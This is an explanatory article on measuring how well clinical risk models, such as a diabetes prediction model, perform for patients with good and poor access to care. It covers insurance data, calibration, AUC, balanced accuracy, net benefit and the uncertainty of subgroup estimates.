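# Measuring how well clinical risk models work for patients with different access to care

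## Risk models, access to care, and how accuracy is scored

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained program that gives each patient a probability or score for having a condition now or developing it later. Clinics, hospitals and insurers use the scores to decide whom to test, treat early or watch more closely. Developers usually train these models on electronic health records, which contain diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits. These records contain little about patients who rarely see a doctor. A model can therefore be less accurate for people who have trouble getting care, even when its accuracy across all patients looks good. The measured difference depends on how researchers define trouble getting care and which kind of accuracy they compute.

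Clinics commonly use risk models to help prevent diabetes. Type 2 diabetes tends to develop over years, so a clinic has time to offer at-risk patients a blood test or a place in a diet and exercise program. Because it cannot call every patient, the clinic runs the model on its patient list, flags those who score above a threshold, and has a nurse phone them.

Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, built a model that could serve this purpose. They took patients with no type 2 diabetes in the record on a given date and drew the inputs from the previous two years: diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, the number of procedures and medications, and age, gender, race and ethnicity. They then checked whether a diabetes diagnosis appeared in the next two years. The model therefore predicted a recorded outcome (the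 outcome as it appears in the data), which can differ from what happened to the patient.

The version that worked best for them was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input. For a diagnosis, x is 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it does not, so a patient without high blood pressure and one whose high blood pressure was never recorded both get a 0. Each b is a weight, and training sets the weights so that the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. Zink and colleagues used a variant called LASSO, which drops inputs that add little.

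### Access to care in the United States

Access to care means being able to get needed care in time and at an affordable price. Insurance is a large part of it, but an insured patient may be unable to afford the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the plan starts to pay. A patient with enough money may still lack transportation to the clinic or childcare.

The United States has no single health insurer. Most people have private insurance, through an employer or bought directly. Medicare, a federal program, covers nearly everyone aged 65 and older, as well as younger people who have end-stage kidney disease or have received federal disability benefits for at least two years, according to *Section B*, a policy chapter from AARP, the association for older Americans. Medicaid is a joint state and federal program for people with low incomes. Its rules vary by state and usually depend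 on income, disability, dependents and pregnancy, according to WTOP's *Medicare vs. Medicaid* (2026). In 2024, private plans covered 66.1% of the population for at least part of the year, Medicare 19.1% and Medicaid 17.6%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2025). The shares add up to more than 100% because some people have more than one kind of coverage in a year.

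Briones and Cohen (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, used interviews from a large federal health survey to estimate that 8.8% of the population was uninsured between February and June 2026. Nearly all of the uninsured were under 65. The rate was 12.6% among adults aged 18 to 64 and 0.7% among people 65 and older.

Delaying care is far more common than lacking insurance. *Americans’ Challenges with Health Care Costs* (2026), a poll summary from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that 28% of adults had skipped or postponed needed care in the past 12 months because of cost. The figure was 62% among uninsured adults under 65 and three in ten among insured adults aged 18 to 64.

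Other surveys give very different totals. The federal data in KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026) show 17% of adults for 2024. Steinzor (2026), in *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts*, reported 50% from a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, but that figure covers only ages 19 to 64, which leaves out the older people who delay care least. The Gallup poll in Newsday's *About 1 in 3 Americans skipped medical care in recent months* (2026) found about a third within three months, but respondents answered for their whole household. The size of the "poor access" population therefore depends a good deal on the question, as it will in any study that sorts patients by their answers.

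### Three ways to form access groups

An access group is a set of patients for whom getting care is about equally easy or difficult. Researchers form these groups using the type of insurance in the record, the patient's housing or neighborhood, or patients' survey answers.

Insurance type is the easiest measure of access to use, because American clinics need it for billing. In KFF's survey, uninsured respondents were about twice as likely as insured ones to have skipped care over cost (62% versus 30%). But only 12.6% of working-age adults are uninsured, so if those rates apply to this age group, roughly 77% of the working-age adults who skip care over cost have insurance. A study that compares uninsured with insured patients would therefore put most people who skip care over cost in the group that is supposed to have better access. This tends to make the two groups look more alike than they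 should, so a small difference between payer types is weak evidence that access makes little difference.

The label "private" also covers a wide range. In the Commonwealth Fund survey that Steinzor reported, 23% of working-age adults were underinsured, meaning they had a plan all year but it did not make care affordable. Half of those who bought plans on the public insurance marketplaces were underinsured. Another 12% of working-age adults had insurance when surveyed but had been uninsured at some point during the year. A record that holds only the payer at the latest visit would miss that gap. Changes in coverage may become more frequent because a federal law will require Medicaid eligibility checks every six months from 2027.

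Medicare is the payer type most likely to mislead as a measure of access, because it mostly indicates age. Only 11.1% of the people on it are under 65, according to *A Data Book* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Comparing Medicare patients with privately insured ones is therefore largely comparing old with young, and older people have more disease, more visits and longer records. Medicare patients under 65 qualify through disability or kidney failure, and in 2023 the program spent an average of $26,781 on each of them, about twice what it spent on a member aged 65 to 74. Neither group represents patients with poor access. If anything, the older members have better access than most people. Only 6% of people aged 65 and over told KFF that their health had worsened because they skipped or postponed care, compared with 24% of adults under 30.

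A patient can also belong to two payer types. About 1.8 million Californians have both Medicare and Medicaid, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *Public health insurance in California*. They make up about a quarter of the state's Medicare enrollees, and a study that groups patients by payer has to decide how to classify them.

To measure housing and neighborhood conditions, researchers link a patient's address to census figures on the income and schooling of people nearby or to property data on the home, or they look for notes that the patient is homeless or moves often. Almost every record has an address, and these measures detect poverty that insurance status does not show. But they measure living conditions, not access to care. A neighborhood average gives the same value to a teacher with a good employer plan and to the uninsured cook next door. Neighborhood income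 is also an unreliable guide to whether care is available, since a poor district may have an excellent free clinic and a comfortable rural one may have no doctor within an hour's drive. Poor housing also makes people ill, so a model may work worse for patients in poor housing mainly because of their illnesses rather than how often they see a doctor.

Survey answers come closest to measuring access itself. In *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care*, Abegaz, Shegena and colleagues (2026) analyzed one such survey from All of Us, a federal research program that links volunteers' answers to their health records. Participants reported whether they had delayed care in the past 12 months for any of nine reasons, and 38% named at least one. The most common reason was out-of-pocket costs (16.7%), but 14.2% had delayed because seeing a provider made them nervous, 11.0% because they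 could not get time off work, and 8.6% because they lacked transport. Insurance type would capture little of this. Insured participants even had slightly higher odds of delaying out of nervousness than uninsured ones.

Grouping patients by survey answers also has weaknesses. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a postponed checkup from a year without treatment. Answers also follow age closely. After Abegaz and colleagues adjusted for income, insurance and other traits, the odds of a delay among people aged 65 to 74 were about a fifth of those among people under 40. A raw comparison of "delayed" with "not delayed" patients is therefore partly a comparison of young with old, with the ages reversed from the Medicare comparison. All of Us participants are volunteers, the access survey is optional, and only 305,860 of about 633,000 had completed it. About 85% of those in the analysis had a college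 education or higher, and people who avoid clinics altogether may well be missing. Outside research programs, as Zink and colleagues point out, neither health records nor insurance claims contain a direct measure of access, which is why so many studies use insurance or address instead.

### Scoring a model

Suppose the diabetes model scores 1,000 patients, and 100 of them develop diabetes within two years. These 100 are the cases, and the other 900 are non-cases. The event rate, the share of patients in a group who are cases, is 10%. The table gives invented but plausible results for three thresholds the clinic might choose, and for flagging nobody.

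| Clinic flags scores above | Cases flagged (of 100) | Non-cases flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 450 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 70% | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| 20% | 40 | 45 | 40% | 95% | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| (flags nobody) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags. At the 10% threshold, it is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged. At the same threshold, it is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity because the model flags more cases, but reduces specificity because it also produces more false alarms.

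Plain accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model sorts correctly: 70 cases plus 720 non-cases out of 1,000, or 79%. It looks like the natural measure, and for rare conditions it is close to useless. A model that flags nobody finds no cases at all, yet it is right about 90% of patients and beats every working threshold in the table. The reason is visible if one writes the measure out:

plain accuracy = (event rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − event rate) × specificity)

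When the event rate is 10%, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity in overall accuracy. In the sample that Zink and colleagues used for their diabetes model, the event rate was only 0.6%, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 99.4% accurate.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by weighting sensitivity and specificity equally. It is their average at a given threshold, here (70% + 80%) / 2 = 75%. Flagging nobody now scores 50%, the same as flagging everybody or tossing a coin. Some studies report the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy, here 25%. The equal weighting is an easily overlooked value judgment that a clinic may or may not share. One case is 1% of the cases in this table, and nine non-cases are 1% of the non-cases, so missing one case lowers balanced accuracy as much as nine false alarms. At an event rate of 0.6%, missing one case would lower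 it as much as about 166 false alarms.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. A common choice is the Youden threshold, which maximizes Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and therefore balanced accuracy. Zink and colleagues chose their threshold this way. In the table, the Youden threshold is 10%, where J is 0.50, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 at the other two thresholds. The rule doesn't account for how many people a clinic can help. At the 10% threshold, the nurse has 250 patients to phone, 70 of whom are cases. If the program has only 85 places, the 20% threshold makes more sense because it flags exactly 85 patients, 40 of whom are cases.

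AUC, also called AUROC or the c-statistic, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 means that the scores order patients no better than chance, and 1 means that every case scores higher than every non-case. The table allows a rough calculation. Its three thresholds divide the scores into four bands, and there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a case with a non-case. The case is in a higher band than the non-case in 64,800 pairs, and both are in the same band in another 15,750. Counting each same-band pair as half gives 72,675 out of 90,000, an AUC of about 0.81. AUC is short for "area under the curve" because it also equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

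AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur, so it depends on the size of the scores. The model in the table is reasonably well calibrated. Of the 290 patients who score between 5% and 10%, 20 (7%) become cases, as do 30 (18%) of the 165 who score between 10% and 20%. Halving every patient's score would leave the order and the AUC of 0.81 unchanged, but every predicted risk would be far too low. A clinic that still flagged scores above 10% would flag only the patients who originally scored above 20%, and sensitivity would fall from 70% to 40%.

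Researchers can compute each of these measures for all patients together or for one access group. The performance gap is the difference in a named measure between two groups. Naming the measure is essential because two groups can have nearly the same AUC but very different sensitivities.

### From fewer visits to thinner records

Poor access to care affects risk models through the medical record. The models use recorded diagnoses, test orders and prescriptions as inputs, and patients who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to receive them. Zink and colleagues found that conditions patients said they had were more likely to be missing from their records if they also reported trouble getting care.

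Suppose a woman's other inputs to the logistic formula put her risk of diabetes at 6%, and a diagnosis of high blood pressure has a weight of 0.7, which doubles the odds. With the diagnosis in her record, she scores about 11%, which is above the clinic's 10% threshold, so the clinic phones her. If she has high blood pressure but has not had it measured in years, the input is 0, her score stays at 6%, and the clinic does not call. Her missing cholesterol and blood sugar tests may make the score even less accurate, and her medication count will be low whether she needs none or cannot afford them.

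Poor access also makes the outcome data less accurate, which is harder to see from the data. A patient is recorded as a case only if someone diagnoses the disease. Imagine 1,000 patients with poor access, of whom 100 develop diabetes within two years but only 60 are diagnosed in that time. The other 40 are recorded as non-cases. If the model flags 15 of those 40, researchers will count 15 correct predictions as false alarms and the 25 missed cases as successes. Training on such data also tends to lower the model's risk scores for people with few visits, because diabetes appears rarer among them than it is.

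Patients with sparse medical records are not necessarily healthy. KFF found that among adults under 65, 27% of the uninsured and 17% of the insured said their health had worsened because they skipped or postponed care. A disease may therefore be more common in the group whose records show it least often.

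## How an overall score can hide a gap between groups

Developers usually report one AUC for all their patients together. To work out what goes into that number, imagine drawing one case and one non-case at random from a population with several access groups. The case comes from group g with a probability equal to g's share of all cases. The non-case comes from group h with a probability equal to h's share of all non-cases. Write AUC(g,h) for the probability that a random case from g scores higher than a random non-case from h. Summing over every combination gives the pooled AUC, the AUC for everybody:

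AUC = Σ over g, h of (share of cases in g) × (share of non-cases in h) × AUC(g,h)

Kallus and Zhou (2019) derived this sum in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* and used the name xAUC for the terms in which the two patients come from different groups. A study that lists one AUC per access group leaves those terms out. They matter to any clinic that works down a single list of patients, because the list ranks patients from different groups against each other.

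In their main example, Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data about 6,167 people from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so by that comparison the model was slightly better for Black defendants. Comparing defendants across the two groups showed a much larger gap. A white defendant who did not reoffend got a lower risk score than a violent Black reoffender in 81.3% of pairs, but a Black defendant who did not reoffend got a lower risk score than a violent white reoffender in only 60.4%. In a model of ten-year coronary risk, the AUC was 0.768 for both men and women, but male cases scored higher than female non-cases in 79.5% of pairs, while female cases scored higher than male non-cases in 73.7%.

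### Two groups with the same AUC

Suppose access groups A and B have the same number of patients and the same event rate. In group A, the scores of cases and non-cases are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 1 for cases and 0 for non-cases. Patients in group B are just as ill but see doctors less often, and the entries missing from their records lower every score by 0.4. The clinic phones everyone who scores above 0.5.

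The difference between two such scores, drawn independently, has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the case scores higher is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Case from | Non-case from | Distance between means | AUC(g,h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 | 0.760 |
| B | B | 1.0 | 0.760 |
| A | B | 1.4 | 0.839 |
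| B | A | 0.6 | 0.664 |

Each combination of case group and non-case group makes up a quarter of all pairs, so the pooled AUC is the average of the four values, 0.756. A developer who saw 0.760 for A, 0.760 for B and 0.756 overall would have no reason to suspect a problem. The within-group values are equal because lowering every score in B by the same amount does not change the order of B's patients. The pooled value hardly changes because B's cases outrank A's non-cases less often, while A's cases outrank B's non-cases more often, by nearly as much. Even if missing records lowered B's scores by a full point, so that B's cases ranked no higher than A's non-cases on average, the pooled AUC would still be 0.735.

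The pooled AUC is even less informative when group B is small. If B contains 10% of the patients, 1% of all pairs have both patients from B, and the pooled AUC is 0.759.

A uniform loss of 0.4 is a simplification, because real gaps in records lower some patients' scores a lot and others' not at all. If a random four-sevenths of B's patients each lost 0.7 instead (the weight of the blood pressure diagnosis in the earlier example), the average loss would still be 0.4, and the AUC within B would drop only to about 0.748.

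The clinic's phone calls differ between the groups far more than the AUCs do. Sensitivity is 69.1% in A and 54.0% in B, so out of 100 cases in each group, the nurse calls 69 in A and 54 in B. Specificity is higher in B, at 81.6% against 69.1% in A. Balanced accuracy averages sensitivity and specificity, which gives 69.1% in A and 67.8% in B, so a gap of 15 percentage points in the share of cases found shrinks to little more than one point in the overall score.

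The choice of threshold explains the near-tie. A score of 0.5 is group A's Youden threshold, so A's balanced accuracy peaks there, and a smooth curve is almost flat near its peak. Lowering all of B's scores by 0.4 has the same effect on B as raising its threshold by 0.4. That threshold is still close to the peak, so balanced accuracy falls only slightly, however many cases move from above the threshold to below it. Balanced accuracy is therefore least sensitive to this kind of error in studies that set the threshold by the Youden rule. Zink and colleagues used this rule in the study that found their diabetes model worked better for All of Us participants with good access to care.

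### The error behind the gap

Group B's problem is one of calibration. When cases and non-cases have normal scores with the same standard deviation of 1 and means one point apart, the ratio of the two curves at score s is e^(s − 0.5). A patient's odds of being a case are therefore

odds = (event rate / (1 − event rate)) × e^(s − 0.5)

Each extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the event rate is 10% in both groups, a patient in A with a score of 0.5 has a risk of 10%. A patient in B with the same score has a risk of 14%, because a complete record would have raised the score to 0.9. Incomplete records lower every score in B by 0.4, which multiplies the predicted odds by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so the predicted odds are a third too low for every patient in B. The average predicted risk in B is about 7.2%, although 10% of patients in B have the event. In effect, the clinic phones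 patients in A once their risk reaches 10% and patients in B once theirs reaches 14%.

Using a threshold of 0.1 for group B removes the gap, because sensitivity and specificity in B both become 69.1%, as in A. Adding 0.4 to B's scores has the same effect and also corrects the cross-group AUCs, which a separate threshold does not change. Both methods require the clinic to know which patients are in B, and ordinary health records do not include this information. Someone also has to estimate the 0.4, which is harder because B's outcome data are incomplete.

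If the nurse can't make more calls, the correction means finding fewer cases in group A. Per 1,000 patients in each group, the clinic originally makes about 347 calls in A and 220 in B. With the corrected threshold, it would make about 347 in each. If it can make only the original 567 calls, it has to raise both thresholds, and it then finds about 62 of the 100 cases in each group. That is eight more cases than before in B and seven fewer in A, a net gain of one.

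### When true risks differ between groups

AUC can also differ between two groups when the model gives every patient exactly the right risk. This can happen, for example, when one group includes patients of all ages and everyone in the other is about 60.

| | Mixed ages | All about 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients by risk | 500 at 2%, 500 at 18% | 500 at 8%, 500 at 12% |
| Cases | 10 + 90 | 40 + 60 |
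| AUC | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity, threshold 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 10% | 72% | 56% |

The event rate is 10% in both groups. The AUC is lower among the 60-year-olds because their true risks are close together, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Medicare patients differ from privately insured patients in a similar way, so an AUC gap between payer types may come from the spread of ages rather than the quality of the records.

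*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the general problem of interpreting disaggregated evaluations, which score a model separately for each group. It considers the main ways in which groups can differ: in their inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how inputs and outcome are related. In none of these settings did the best possible predictor guarantee equal performance across groups. This holds even with unlimited data and a representative sample, so collecting data from more patients does not remove the difference.

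A gap in sensitivity can be misread in the same way. Suppose group B's patients really were healthier than A's, with an event rate of 6.9% instead of 10%, which makes their odds a third lower. Their scores, all 0.4 lower, would then be perfectly calibrated, yet every AUC in the first table would stay the same, as would the sensitivities of 69.1% and 54.0%. Pfohl and colleagues connect this to a known conflict between two ideas of fairness. When event rates differ, a model that fits each group well will be calibrated in each, but its sensitivity and specificity will generally differ between them. Equalizing sensitivity here would require overstating the risk of B's healthier patients. The same effect may partly explain the cross-group gap in the coronary model, since a model that correctly gave women lower risks would also rank female cases lower against male non-cases.

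Calibration can distinguish a group whose risk the model understates from one whose risk is truly lower, and theory supports relying on it for models that predict future illness. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, examines how performance changes with case mix, the makeup of a patient population. Most prognostic models predict an effect from its causes, so a different case mix means a different distribution of risk factors. Patients with the same risk factors still have the same risk, so a calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUC changes. Most diagnostic models infer a cause from its effects, so a different case mix means a different frequency of the disease, and calibration changes while AUC stays the same. A change in calibration is therefore the stronger warning sign in a model that predicts diabetes, while a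 change in AUC is the stronger one in a model that detects an existing disease from its symptoms. Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models and found, as expected, that AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, though only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

Poor access can cause a calibration check to miss a problem in two ways. The first is by limiting the information in patients' records. Suppose the 60-year-olds in the table actually had risks of 2% and 18%, like the mixed-age group, but their records contained so little information that the model could barely tell them apart. Of the patients it scored at 8%, five-eighths would have a risk of 2% and three-eighths a risk of 18%. Those proportions would be reversed among the patients it scored at 12%. Calibration would still be perfect, and the AUC would still be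 0.56. Even together, the two measures cannot distinguish a group whose patients have similar risks from one about which the model has little information, and in the second case the model is serving those patients poorly.

The other involves recorded outcomes. Suppose the event rate in group B is 10% after all, but a third of B's cases go undiagnosed. The recorded event rate is then 6.7%. Researchers who compared it with the average predicted risk of 7.2% would conclude that the model slightly overstates B's risk, when it actually understates the odds by a third. If the undiagnosed cases were a random third, the sensitivity among recorded cases would still be 54.0%. That would be the only sign of a problem, and researchers could not distinguish it from the harmless gap that appears when a group is healthier.

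Pfohl and colleagues propose a method they call controlled evaluation to separate some of these explanations. Researchers reweight the whole population so that the distribution of its inputs matches the group's, then compare the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in the group. If the difference disappears, the mix of patients accounts for it. Weighting by score instead of by inputs checks whether patients with equal scores have equal event rates in both populations. This would expose the original error in group B, where the event rate at a score of 0.5 is 14% rather than 10%.

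Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on U.S. Census Bureau data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs explained much of the performance gap in a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, but generally did not explain the gap in a model that predicted enrollment in public health insurance.

A very poor model can pass the test if it treats patients with the same inputs the same way, because it may then perform equally badly for matching patients in both populations. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data are distorted, for example by missing diagnoses, no such analysis is valid without explicit assumptions about how the distortion arose.

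### The dispute over balanced accuracy

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and classed balanced accuracy as "inadvisable". *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, makes two objections to balanced accuracy.

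Van Calster and colleagues think sensitivity and specificity should almost never get equal weight in medicine, because missed cases and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Missing a case of ovarian cancer does more harm than an unnecessary operation, and missing a case of future diabetes does more harm than a wasted phone call. They also object to the Youden threshold, which for a calibrated model is the point at which predicted risk equals the event rate (10% in the example of groups A and B), because how common a disease is need not reflect the value of finding a case. They want doctors and patients to set the threshold by weighing the consequences.

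The second objection is that balanced accuracy is an improper measure, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. Moving the clinic's threshold is enough to make this happen in the two-group example.

| Clinic flags scores above | Sensitivity, A / B | Specificity, A / B | Balanced accuracy, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (risk of 3.9% in A) | 93.3% / 86.4% | 30.9% / 46.0% | 62.1% / 66.2% |
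| 0.5 (risk of 10% in A) | 69.1% / 54.0% | 69.1% / 81.6% | 69.1% / 67.8% |
| 1.5 (risk of 23% in A) | 30.9% / 18.4% | 93.3% / 97.1% | 62.1% / 57.8% |

The model makes the same mistake about group B in every row, and the clinic always finds a smaller share of B's cases. But at the lowest threshold, balanced accuracy is four points higher for B. A researcher who used that threshold would report that the model works better for patients with poor access.

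Van Calster and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumor, 23% more than the model predicted. At a threshold of 10%, its balanced accuracy was 0.799. After they corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, but specificity fell from 64.3% to 41.5%. Balanced accuracy therefore dropped to 0.700, although the predictions were now closer to the truth. The AUC stayed at 0.911. Balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold is near the event rate, here 49%, and underestimating the risks had the same effect as raising the threshold from 10% toward that value.

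Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to fixed thresholds in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They reviewed papers from major machine learning conferences and found that most relied on a single threshold or on the top-ranked predictions. They recommend measures that cover a range of thresholds, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case).

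Balanced accuracy still has advantages. Van Amsterdam points out that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when only the ratio of cases to non-cases changes, which is useful when one access group has twice the event rate of another. Balanced accuracy also doesn't require an estimate of how harmful false negatives are relative to false positives. Many studies of access use research databases and don't consider a particular treatment, so any such estimate would be a guess. And because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, it can reflect calibration errors that don't affect a group's own AUC.

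Reporting sensitivity and specificity side by side has nearly all of these advantages, and Van Calster and colleagues accept it as a descriptive addition. Their average is more compact, but it hides the direction of the error. For a group with poor access, the direction is the most important information, because too many phone calls and too many missed cases need opposite corrections.

### Net benefit

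Van Calster and colleagues prefer to judge a model's decisions by net benefit, which puts an explicit price on false alarms. Let t be the risk at which calling a patient and not calling are equally good. At that risk, the expected benefit of reaching a case, t × benefit, equals the expected harm of a needless call, (1 − t) × harm. One false alarm therefore costs t / (1 − t) as much as one case found is worth, and for N patients

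net benefit = (cases flagged / N) − (t / (1 − t)) × (non-cases flagged / N)

With a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one case found. Before its correction, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumors among the 894 women, for a net benefit of 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.443. The correction made the model more accurate and net benefit rose slightly, to 0.444, whereas balanced accuracy fell. Researchers compare a model's net benefit with that of flagging everybody and that of flagging nobody, which is always zero. If there is no agreed threshold, they plot net benefit over a range of reasonable ones, a method called decision curve analysis.

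Net benefit differs only slightly between groups A and B. At the 10% threshold, the clinic gains the equivalent of 38.3 cases per 1,000 patients in A and 35.6 in B. The difference is small because the patients in B whom the clinic wrongly leaves out have true risks between 10% and 14%. If 10% is the break-even point, calling them would have been only slightly better than not calling. When the threshold equals the event rate, net benefit is the event rate times Youden's J, so it hides the gap just as balanced accuracy does.

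Suppose the clinic chose 10% only because the Youden rule gave that threshold, and finding a case is really worth 19 wasted calls, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%. With each false alarm weighted at 1/19, flagging scores above 0.5 gives a net benefit of 54.5 per 1,000 in A and 45.3 in B, compared with 52.6 for calling everybody. Using the model is then slightly better than calling everybody for patients with good access and clearly worse for patients with poor access. Whether the 15-point gap in sensitivity is a minor inefficiency or a serious failure therefore depends on how much a missed case matters, which can't be determined from accuracy data alone.

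Net benefit is harder to compare between groups whose event rates differ, because it can never exceed the event rate. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out a related flaw: a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does most harm where the disease is most common. They propose a subgroup version,

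subgroup net benefit = 1 − event rate + λ × net benefit

where λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as never having had the disease). A group scores 1 if the disease places no burden on it, and 0 if everyone in it is an untreated case.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention program, using 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database. Diabetes is several times more common among ethnic minorities in the UK. With no program, the subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated the risk of Asian participants, and their gain of 55 shrank by 32 (95% interval 16 to 49). Much like group B, they lost over half of what the program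 could have given them because missing information made their predicted risks too low. A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the difference between Asian and white participants by 25, but only by making both groups worse off.

The second example, lung cancer screening, concerns the trade-off that arises when capacity is limited, as when a nurse can make only so many calls. With enough scans for only 3% of people, using different pairs of thresholds for the poorest fifth and for everyone else changed the total benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but the difference for the poorest fifth was 4.2. In that setting, favoring the poorest fifth reduced the total benefit very little.

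### How uncertain a group's score is

All the figures for groups A and B so far assume unlimited data. A real study estimates sensitivity from the cases it has, and in a small access group there may be few. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the standard error of a sensitivity p as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

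where n is the number of *cases*, however many patients the group contains. For specificity, n is the number of non-cases. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The standard error of a gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this to B's sensitivity of 54.0% and to the true gap of 15.2 points.

| Cases in each group | 95% interval for B's sensitivity | Width (points) | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
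|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.8% to 79.2% | 50 | −19.2 to 49.6 |
| 50 | 40.2% to 67.8% | 28 | −3.7 to 34.0 |
| 130 | 45.4% to 62.6% | 17 | 3.5 to 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 50.9% to 57.1% | 6 | 11.0 to 19.4 |

With 15 cases per group, the study is nearly useless for this purpose, and the formula itself is only rough at that size. With 50 cases per group, a researcher who found exactly the true gap still could not rule out a gap of zero. Reporting "no significant difference" from such a study would be correct but misleading. AUC is also uncertain. By the formula Whittle and colleagues use, an AUC of 0.76 in a group of 1,300 patients with 130 cases has an interval of about 0.04 on either side.

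Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, which takes about 380 cases when sensitivity is 54%. To include that many cases, the access group would need 3,800 patients at an event rate of 10%, and nearly 64,000 at the 0.6% rate in Zink and colleagues' diabetes sample. Riley and colleagues note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing a model on new patients are too small to give reliable answers even for all patients combined, and each access group is smaller still.

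Some studies report much narrower intervals than this formula allows, because they take the interval from repeated data splits. The researchers divide their patients at random into a training set and a test set, train and score the model, and then repeat the whole procedure with a new division, perhaps 100 times. They treat the 100 scores as 100 independent measurements, and divide their standard deviation by √100. But the scores are not independent, since every split draws on the same patients. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of the average over K random splits as

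variance = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ

Here σ² is the variance of a score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits, which arises because the splits share patients. As the number of splits grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches τ. The formula comes from *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999). A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the fraction of patients in the test set.

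Suppose group B has 130 cases and each split puts a fifth of them, 26, in the test set. A single estimate of B's sensitivity then has a standard error of 9.8 points. Under the approximation, averaging 100 splits reduces it to 4.5 points, which gives an interval of about 9 points on either side. This is almost the same as the 130-case row of the table, because the study still has only 130 cases. Researchers who divide the single-split standard error by √100 would report an interval of less than 2 points on either side, about five times too narrow. With 1,000 splits, they would report about half a point. With enough splits, this method would make any gap look statistically significant.

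The problem also affects ordinary cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into a few parts, often five, and use each part once as the test set. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that the usual variance estimate is too small because each patient is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in the different parts correlated. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested this on about 1,800 datasets by setting aside half of each as a check. The 95% intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7 and contained the AUC in the held-out half only 55% of the time. Nadeau and Bengio's correction raised this to about 76%, and using the standard deviation across the five parts without dividing it by √5 raised it to 87%.

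Splitting the data repeatedly also makes the score depend less on the luck of a single split. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, 20 splits reduced the noise in the score as much as a test set up to about 11 times as large would have. The average over many splits is therefore a better estimate than the result of one split, although the spread across splits is a poor guide to how far that average may be from the true value.

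## Simulated gaps in patient records

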